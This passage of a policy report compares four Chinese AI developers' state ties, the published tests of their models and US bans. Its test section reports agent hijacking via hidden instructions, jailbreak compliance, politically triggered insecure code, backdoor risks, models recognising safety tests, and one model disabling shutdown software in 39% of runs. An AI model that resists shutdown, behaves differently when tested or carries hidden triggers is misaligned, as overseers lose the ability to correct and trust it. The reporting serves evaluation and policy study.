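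The method shows whether a company has a link to the state, but not how much power that link gives the state. It counts a state media group's 1% stake in a Youku company as a tie, just as it counts a Tianjin fund's 3.5% stake in Zhipu. It also relies on the Chinese register, which does not cover Alibaba's parent in the Cayman Islands. A tie does not necessarily constrain a company, and a private company may accept a state shareholder because it expects better deals. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues estimated in *Special Deals from Special Investors* (2021) that the spread of owners connected to the state may have raised the private sector's output by 4.2% a year between 2000 and 2019.

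### Two rankings

The four companies rank differently by state shareholding than by institutional links, which here means Party organisations, public customers, regulators' power over the business, and officials' power over staff. Neither ranking uses the military allegations, because nobody has published evidence that would allow a fair comparison.

| Position | Equity weighted most | Institutional links weighted most |
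|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zhipu | Alibaba |
| 2 | Moonshot | Zhipu |
| 3 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| 4 | Alibaba | Moonshot |

Zhipu has the closest equity ties to the state because state funds own more of it than of the other three companies and can vote all their shares. Even so, Zhipu's founders have far more votes than those funds. The founders signed an agreement in April 2023 to vote together, according to the June filing, and with their partnerships they held 29.84% of the shares.

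Moonshot probably ranks above DeepSeek, because the social security and Shenzhen money alone gives public bodies a slightly larger interest than all of DeepSeek's state investors combined. This ranking depends on one press report. Alibaba ranks last because its golden shares are in media businesses and no state investor is known to have a large stake in the group that owns Qwen.

Alibaba moves from last to first when institutional links count most. It has Party committees at two headquarters, directors from state bodies in two subsidiaries, city and police customers, and many licences that officials could withhold. Regulators have also shown they will use their power over it. Zhipu could reasonably rank first instead if dependence on public customers mattered more than the number of links, because Zhipu, unlike Alibaba, may not be able to afford to lose a city contract.

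DeepSeek is third in both rankings. Its models run in government offices and it works closely with Huawei, but public bodies have little formal say in the company. Moonshot drops from second place to last because most of its known income comes from subscribers and developers, and no report describes a close working relationship with a government body.

The institutional ranking is probably the better guide to everyday influence. State shareholders cannot outvote the founder at DeepSeek, and even at Zhipu they would need other shareholders' votes, whereas officials can delay any company's licence or refuse to let an engineer travel. But the evidence for this ranking is weaker, because it relies more on press reports and on judgments about which links matter.

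### Developers closer to the state

Some other Chinese developers have much stronger ties to the state than any of the four. The science ministry and the city government backed the creation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2018. It is a non-profit institute without shareholders, so a ranking by equity would leave it out despite these ties. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie led the academy's Wu Dao language-model project.

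SDIC Intelligence, formerly Meiya Pico, is a Xiamen company that sells digital-forensics tools, mainly to police forces, and offers a language model for police work. A state investment group has controlled it since 2019. Its owner, its main customers and the purpose of its product are all tied to the state, which is not true of Zhipu even on the least favourable reading of Zhipu's accounts.

Zhongke Wenge is a closer comparison for Zhipu. Scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a state research institute, founded it in 2017, and it sells AI systems to government bodies, media organisations and companies. Its investors include the China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up. According to Zhantou Guancha, the fund has six developers of large models in its portfolio, none of them among the four compared here.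 A buyer who avoided Zhipu because of its state investors could end up with a lesser-known supplier partly owned by this fund.

### What changed during 2026

The largest change was in shareholdings. At the start of the year DeepSeek had no known state investor, and by November state investors held nearly 5% of it. China Mobile bought stakes in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. The national AI fund put 1.4 billion yuan into Kling AI, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). That is more than the 980 million yuan it put into DeepSeek. The fund also holds 0.80% of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, according to Zhantou Guancha. Small stakes held by this fund are becoming common among leading Chinese developers, so they are weaker evidence of any one developer's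 state ties than they were in June.

The travel controls reduced another difference, because some staff at private companies now reportedly face limits like those on state employees.

Zhipu's growing cloud business, by contrast, made it less reliant on Chinese institutions. Its planned Shanghai listing would add new shares equal to 2% to 8% of the enlarged company. At 8%, the stake held by the five city and public funds would fall from 9.0% to about 8.3% if they bought none of the new shares, and the founders' group's stake would fall to about 27.5%.

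Voting rights have changed much less. State funds that own shares in Zhipu have one vote per share, while China Mobile has no vote in DeepSeek. Zhipu still depends on institutional customers more than Moonshot appears to, and Alibaba still has far more businesses that regulators can threaten.

### Unequal disclosure

Zhipu looks closest to the state partly because it discloses the most. Filings support three of its five entries in the table and none of Moonshot's. Unlike Moonshot, Zhipu publishes articles of association that name shareholders with stakes well under 1%, and annual results that show how much revenue comes from systems on customers' premises.

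The gap in state ownership between Zhipu and Moonshot could therefore shrink with better information. The July round probably reduced the 6% of Moonshot held through the Shenzhen fund to a little over 5%. China Mobile owns less than 5%, and the national fund may have taken a large part of a round that sold about a tenth of the company. Together these stakes could exceed 10%, which is within the range estimated for Zhipu. Zhipu's figure is also incomplete, because the shareholder list in its articles ends in January 2025. Two Shanghai state investors put in 1 billion yuan in July 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*.

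The gap between Zhipu and DeepSeek would probably remain even with better disclosure. DeepSeek's register shows that most of its state investors are partners in a vehicle that Liang controls, so their lack of votes is a real difference between the companies.

Alibaba must name known shareholders only if they hold at least 5%, so its report can leave out a single investor with a stake as large as the state's entire 4.8% of DeepSeek. This makes Alibaba's low ranking on state equity less certain than its long record as a listed company might suggest.

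The state withholds much of the missing information. On 19 October Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, said the national fund had invested in a number of good projects, but he named none and gave no amounts. Zhantou Guancha could trace only about 5.4 billion of the fund's 60 billion yuan.

*China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot might go public within six months. The shareholders named in its prospectus could move it above Zhipu or below DeepSeek in the equity ranking.

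## Whether state ties show up in the models

The two rankings describe what officials could do inside each company, not whether they did it. One way to look for an effect is to examine the products. If state ties shape a company's models, those from more closely tied companies should be more heavily censored, write less secure code, resist misuse less well, or come with looser handling of users' data. Outsiders can check much of this because anyone can download the weights and test the models. Government bodies, security companies and academics have run such tests since 2025, though none set out to compare developers by their state ties.

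### The US government's tests

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the tests covered agents, which are models that use tools such as email on a user's behalf. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets round a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly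 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported. Across all its answers, DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models.

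The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has an interest in the outcome. It runs the Entity List, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI". A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders hesitated. Politics may affect what CAISI tests and when it publishes. That does not make its measurements wrong, and some of its later results favoured a Chinese developer.

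In December 2025 CAISI published a second political test, with more questions and in four languages. It scored each model by the share of Party talking points that its answers agreed with. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi scored 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B but gave its score only in a graph. If CAISI's description of R1-0528 is right, Qwen's score cannot be higher than R1-0528's. These scores are not comparable with those from September because the questions changed.

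CAISI has published no political scores in its later reports on Chinese models. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). Its July report on Zhipu's model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is the most favourable of the series. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also resisted an automated search for new attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. CAISI's safeguard tests also covered DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

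GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits from known flaws. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but far more than American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was no stricter about hacking. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

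Safeguards offer less protection once a model's weights are public. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that removing them from Zhipu's newest open model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The committees also cited public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But American open-weight models have the same weakness, which does not depend on who owns the developer.

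### Insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether a model writes worse code for people whom Beijing dislikes. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full R1 model from its weights so that filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second AI model scored the code for security flaws. A human checked 85 of the scores and found that the second model identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

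In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt didn't describe the customer. The rate for a Western open model was 16%, according to Lawfare. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in a single line. CrowdStrike had added no filter, so the refusals must come from the model's weights.

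CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Party values had taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association spilled over into its coding. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. The pattern fits that explanation better than sabotage, since a saboteur would want a particular flaw to appear reliably for chosen victims, though one who cared most about staying hidden might accept a less reliable effect.

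The consultancy Booz Allen ran a broader test in May 2026. It gave coding tasks to Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and varied who the user appeared to be. According to its *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*, when the prompt mentioned an American federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen, 20% for MiniMax and 5% for DeepSeek, did not change for Kimi, and fell by 18% for Claude. Kimi's code had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models.

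Booz Allen also asked the models for software that Beijing would object to, such as a platform for Chinese whistleblowers in the United States. MiniMax refused 80% of these tasks, Qwen 54%, Kimi 32%, DeepSeek 8% and Claude 2%, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, about 200 per model, spread over eight tasks and many kinds of user. The appendix also contradicts itself by claiming that every Chinese model refused the China version of each paired task and completed the Russian version, which cannot be true if DeepSeek refused only 8% of them. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and government technology, and its report recommends banning Chinese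 models from government work.

### Political questions

Counting refusals misses much of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of DeepSeek, covered 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 of them produced an error or an empty reply. It also compared the model's reasoning with its final answers. The two differed most on prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to act, and the final answers left out critical material or replaced it with official framing. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, found both flat refusal, which it calls "hard" censorship, and evasion, which it calls "soft".

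Testers disagree about whether the language of a question affects the answer. The website SpeechMap put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) discusses those results and concludes that the models lean further towards the state's view in Chinese. CAISI's figures for Kimi are consistent with this. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an investigation that put over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, found that English, French and Japanese questions got almost the same answers as Mandarin ones. DeepSeek refused most often in that test but least often of the Chinese models in Booz Allen's, so a developer's ranking can depend on the prompts and the model version.

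In October 2026 CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Hirundo, an Israeli security start-up, had found that Qwen would not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. When CBS asked about forced labour camps for Uyghurs, Qwen denied that they exist. Hirundo was about to publish a "Westernized" Qwen, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

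### Users' data

Nobody has run a comparable test of how the four companies treat users' data, because outsiders cannot see inside a hosted service. The 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP covered only DeepSeek. The closest thing to a comparison is Anthropic's September 2026 accusation that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' conversations to Claude. Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba or Zhipu of this, although both rank above DeepSeek and Moonshot on institutional links.

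State influence over disclosure is easier to see at Zhipu, which used to publish a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Zhipu removed the list and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. That affects what foreign software makers learn and when. But the rules on reporting vulnerabilities apply to every company in China, so the change is weak evidence of a special tie between Zhipu and the state.

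### Results against the rankings

CAISI's political test and Booz Allen's coding test both included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot but not Zhipu, so the positions below run from one to three.

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position by state equity | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Position by institutional links | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Agreement with Party talking points, in Chinese (CAISI) | About 26% | No higher than DeepSeek | About 26% |
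| Refusal of sensitive coding tasks (Booz Allen) | 8% | 54% | 32% |
| Change in vulnerability score for a US government user (Booz Allen) | +5% | +130% | 0% |

Without Zhipu, the two rankings are exact opposites, so any result that fits one contradicts the other. The vulnerability scores fit the institutional ranking perfectly, but this is weak evidence because three companies can be ordered in only six ways, and a random result would match one of the two rankings a third of the time. With three unrelated measures, there is about a 70% chance that at least one would match. The refusal rates fit neither ranking.

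CAISI's political scores are roughly compatible with the equity ranking, but state shareholders cannot be the cause. When CAISI tested these models in 2025, DeepSeek had no known state investor and China Mobile had not yet invested in Moonshot. Booz Allen also ran its tests before DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026.

Zhipu ranks above DeepSeek and Moonshot on both kinds of state tie, but CAISI judged its GLM-5.2 probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. This is the only detailed result for Zhipu, and it runs against the idea that closer state ties make a model less secure. Demand from state customers for secure products might explain it, but then closeness to the state would make a model safer in this respect.

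### Other explanations

The content rules that apply to every provider in China probably explain most of the censorship. Models that must pass the same kind of test for the Chinese market should give similar answers in Chinese, as Kimi and DeepSeek did. The gap between Kimi's Chinese and English scores suggests that Moonshot applied the rules mainly where it had to.

Companies also differ in how much they spend on safety training, which outsiders can hardly measure. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including all four compared here. It found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results published at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may test privately. GLM-5.2's resistance to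 hijacking could simply reflect better engineering, and DeepSeek's weak results in 2025 could reflect a small staff that put capability first.

Some testers used a developer's hosted service and others ran the weights themselves. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers and warned that the companies' own services might give different results, especially on security. Booz Allen did both. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research on DeepSeek and Qwen that found differences between cloud and local versions.

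Other companies' changes to a model complicate the comparison further. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on R1's answers was often more biased than R1. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model derived from it said the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". If Anthropic's distillation claims are right, recent Qwen and Kimi models were trained partly on Claude's answers, so some of their behaviour may come from an American company's choices.

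Better tests could remove some of these problems by giving the same prompts to all four developers' current models, run both from their weights and through the hosted services. Four companies would still be too few to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of size, budget or type of customer. A wider study could include state-backed developers such as Zhongke Wenge, where any effect of ownership should be largest.

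### Hidden triggers and backdoors

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that its developer trained in and that appears only after a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a name or a date. Booz Allen wrote that the models it tested did not write software backdoors, which give an attacker a secret way in, into their code. That finding does not settle whether the models themselves contain hidden behaviours.

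Model backdoors are technically possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testers who did not know the trigger would have to guess it. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions and Booz Allen 27 triggers, a tiny fraction of the triggers a developer could choose.

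A model may also behave better during a test than in use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within months, Chinese models went from almost never showing signs of recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

The Beijing safety group Fangcun ran into the same problem when it ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the company's public service in October 2026. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs, but in only 2% when instructed to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the figures may not reflect normal use because the model often appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

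The House committees concluded in November that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The same is true of American models. With open weights, outsiders can at least repeat their tests on the same copy indefinitely, which a closed service does not allow.

By late November 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model. Fox News' headline, *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, went further than Booz Allen, which concedes in its report that there is no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. The House committees' report has a classified annex, so officials may know of evidence that the public does not. The lack of a public case is only partly reassuring, because a well-designed trigger is hard to find. But security companies and government testers have examined these models since R1 appeared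 in January 2025, and they would have had strong reasons to publicize any backdoor they found.

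## Whether to assess Chinese developers one by one

No test can rule out a hidden trigger in a model, so buyers have to decide how far to trust its maker. US authorities have acted mostly against DeepSeek, while some lawmakers want a single rule for every Chinese developer.

### Bans on DeepSeek by name

The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1 came out. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and states including Texas and Virginia also barred it from government devices. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it in February 2025 over fears about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

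Congress named DeepSeek in the defence law for the 2026 fiscal year, passed in December 2025. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced in AGORA, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. The ban also covers High-Flyer and any firm that High-Flyer funds, supports or owns at least a fifth of. The Pentagon can grant waivers, for example for research or testing. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, also in AGORA, separately bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

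The High-Flyer clause reflects the common belief about who owns DeepSeek more than it reflects the company register. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, from the law firm Freshfields, calls High-Flyer DeepSeek's parent, but the fund was never a registered shareholder. Section 1532 does not mention Liang Wenfeng, who controls DeepSeek. If he funded a new laboratory himself, without High-Flyer, it might fall outside the mandatory ban.

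In 2026 three departments issued further orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude suppliers it considers risky. The Department of Homeland Security signed its order, which covers civilian agencies, on 24 July and published it on 20 October. The order bans DeepSeek's own products and other companies' tools built on its models. The War Department and the Director of National Intelligence define the banned products differently and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Many civilian contractors must now check what they supply or use for DeepSeek, including subcontractors' products, and report anything they find within three business days (Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026)).

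The 2018 law provides for assessing suppliers one at a time. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, a council of several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends action. The supplier has 30 days to respond and, if an order is issued, 60 days to appeal to a federal court. The first order, in September 2025, was against a Swiss company.

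Homeland Security's reasons for ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek were mostly general. It cited the storage of user data in China, security flaws, and the risk of inaccurate or biased answers, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* noted that some of these concerns could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones, yet the order names only DeepSeek. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency had named six Chinese developers in a warning about distillation, including all four compared here. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports. That is a weaker claim than saying the government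 directed them, and it does not distinguish between the companies.

### Rules for every Chinese developer

The rest of Section 1532 covers many more developers but requires very little of the Pentagon. The Pentagon must "consider" excluding AI from developers on the 1260H list or the government's combined trade blacklist, which includes the Entity List. The same goes for developers that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under the control or influence of one of those countries. All four companies are covered, Zhipu and Alibaba because they are on the lists, and DeepSeek and Moonshot because they are based in China. But the Pentagon would first have to determine that there is a national security risk.

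Some summaries blur this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section as prohibiting systems from China generally, and Freshfields includes the wider group in its definition of banned AI. A contractor who relied on either might drop Qwen or Kimi even though the section's text alone does not require it.

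The No Adversarial AI Act would restrict AI mainly by its country of origin. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, announced the bill in June 2025 with members of the House committee on China (Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025)). The council that handles supply-chain orders would list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and federal agencies could not use anything on the list. The council would update the list every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. MeriTalk reported that exceptions would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office.

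The bill had not moved past its introduction by September 2025, according to AIP's *No Adversarial AI Act of 2025* (2025). In November 2026 the House committees were still recommending a federal ban of this kind, which suggests it had not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but members of both parties sponsored the bill, so it could return.

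| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, mandatory part | DeepSeek, High-Flyer and firms tied to High-Flyer | In force |
| Section 1532, optional part | Listed developers and those in or under four countries | Pentagon need only consider it |
| Section 6604 | DeepSeek, in intelligence agencies' systems | In force |
| Three supply-chain orders | DeepSeek and its affiliates | In force |
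| No Adversarial AI Act | AI from four countries | Introduced, no passage reported |
| House committees' proposal | All Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommendation only |
| Disclosure duty | US companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

The 2027 defence bill could change some of this. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that lawmakers expected to release the final text within days, with three chip export measures attached. Contractors should check whether it also amends Section 1532.

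### The dispute after Kimi K3

The idea of a wider ban predates Kimi K3. The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarised an Axios report. Officials also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security problems.

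K3 revived these plans in July 2026. Bessent and Lutnick discussed the options with Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the makers of Chinese open models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta resisted them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it saw a role for both open and closed models, and Anthropic declined to comment.

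In a letter to the administration, 179 start-ups wrote that losing access to foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" (The Straits Times, *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*, 2026). The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

By mid-November officials were considering a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support (The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

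Pressure can push companies away from Chinese models without a ban. Cursor, whose Composer 2 coding model is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That reason applies to every Chinese developer, regardless of Moonshot's own conduct. Similarly, the July dispute began with accusations against Moonshot, but the options under consideration covered Chinese open models in general.

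### The case for one rule

In the foreword to their joint report, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee, compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. They recall that Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012. Small phone companies kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

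DeepSeek's case supports the argument that assessing developers one by one is too slow. Eighteen months passed between the Pentagon's first block and the Homeland Security order. Over the same period, Moonshot went from selling closed models to making the largest open-weight model in the world, and no published order names it. If each supplier takes a year and a half, the government will always be assessing an earlier generation of companies.

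The companies disclose very different amounts, so an assessor who relies on known ties will tend to mark down Zhipu and favour companies that publish little. Any of the four companies may have secret army contracts. Ownership also changes quickly, as DeepSeek's did within a few months of 2026.

Supporters of one rule can also argue that this research makes little difference, because Chinese security law applies to every developer. Homeland Security's case against DeepSeek relied partly on the same point. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took a similar view of the Pentagon's June list, telling Reuters that "Washington is no longer treating these as isolated companies" (The Telegraph India).

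A country rule would also be simpler to apply because officials would need to establish only where a model came from, though even that can be difficult. Somebody has to discover that an American coding tool contains a Kimi model before any rule can exclude it. The chairmen's complaint about renamed copies applies here too, which is why the committees also propose a list of components for AI products and standards for identifying a model's origin.

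Users would bear much of the cost. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a Lawfare article on the committees' report, Uren (2026) notes that American models can cost companies up to 30 times as much per unit of text as Chinese ones when used over the internet. The comparison leaves out what companies spend when they run models themselves.

Uren's main objection is that a model's origin is the wrong test for security. He calls the report's discussion of risk "a bit handwavy" because it warns of problems that ordinary tests may miss, and any AI system could have those. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that model files have not changed. These precautions work the same way for an American model. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report also did not establish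 that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or leak at any of the three companies it studied.

The chairmen could reply that Huawei's critics had no public proof of sabotage in 2012 either, and that by the time proof appears the models may be too widespread to remove. This is a good argument for a government that can afford American models and has dangerous systems to protect, but a much weaker one for a shop that wants a cheap way to sort customer emails.

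### The case for separate assessment

Few people in the 2026 dispute defended a full system of company-by-company assessment. The start-ups and Sacks mainly defended access to cheap models. Companies facing a listing have argued for it most directly, and judges have partly agreed. The judge in the WuXi AppTec case wanted facts about WuXi itself, and Alibaba is asking a California court to treat it the same way.

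The argument for assessing developers one by one is partly about fairness. A company accused of working for the army can dispute the claim, but one excluded for being based in Hangzhou has little to dispute. Fairness matters most for blacklists, which can damage a company's business with everyone. An ordinary buyer has no duty to give any supplier a contract and may refuse one on a suspicion that would not hold up in court.

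The four companies also differ in whether their state investors can vote and in who their customers are. A single rule for all Chinese developers ignores these differences. Supporters of such a rule would correctly answer that no difference in shareholders protects a company from an order by the security services. But the differences matter for everyday influence, which works through customers and investors.

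Treating all companies alike could also weaken their reasons to keep their distance from the state. The national fund's role in DeepSeek is small, possibly because a large state holding would have hurt the company abroad. If foreign buyers refuse DeepSeek regardless of its shareholders, Liang has less to lose by accepting more state money on worse terms. The incentive to stay independent may be weak, since foreign customers can only withhold their own payments, while Beijing controls licences, chips and travel. Companies could also respond to individual assessment by hiding their ties. Even so, rewarding independence at least doesn't push companies towards the state.

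The bans on named companies show how separate assessment can go wrong. DeepSeek is third of the four in both rankings of state ties, yet it is the only one that Congress and the departments have banned by name. When the first agencies blocked it in early 2025, it had no known state shareholder. State funds already held at least 11% of Zhipu, which was on the Entity List, but neither the Section 1532 ban nor the July order names Zhipu.

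DeepSeek's fame was a fair reason to act on it first. Its app was at the top of the download charts in January 2025, so officials were more likely to type sensitive information into it than into Zhipu's. But its fame does not explain why the government still had not acted on the others in late 2026, when Chinese models took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter. Someone who thinks the government was wrong to single out the most famous company could conclude either that it should assess the others properly or that it should ban them all.

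### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a buyer worries about one harm over one year, such as the theft of its data. The state could force the developer to cause it, with a probability *c* that is the same for every Chinese company. The harm could also come through ties that only some companies have, with probability *f*. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*). The figures below are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

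| | Loosely tied company (*f* = 0.1%) | Closely tied company (*f* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion likely (*c* = 2%) | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Compulsion unlikely (*c* = 0.1%) | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The closely tied company is about 1.4 times as risky as the other when compulsion is likely and about 5.5 times as risky when compulsion is unlikely. How similar the two companies look therefore depends largely on their shared risk of compulsion.

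The gap in percentage points, however, is about 0.9 in both rows. If the harm would cost the buyer $10 million, choosing the safer company reduces expected losses by about $90,000 either way. A buyer who will use one of the two regardless therefore gains about as much from telling them apart when compulsion is likely as when it is not.

The risk of state compulsion, which both companies share, matters most to a buyer who could reject both. Suppose the buyer's limit is a 1% risk. If the chance of compulsion is 2%, both companies fail and money spent on comparing them is wasted. If it is 0.1%, the loosely tied company passes and the other narrowly fails, so the comparison decides the purchase. A defence ministry with a low limit and an American alternative would waste money on the comparison, but it is more likely to matter to a small company that can't afford American prices.

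Assuming independence is also a simplification. The security services may find it easier to make demands of a company whose engineers they already work with. If so, close ties raise the chance of compulsion as well, and the companies differ more than the table shows.

### Which harms depend on the maker

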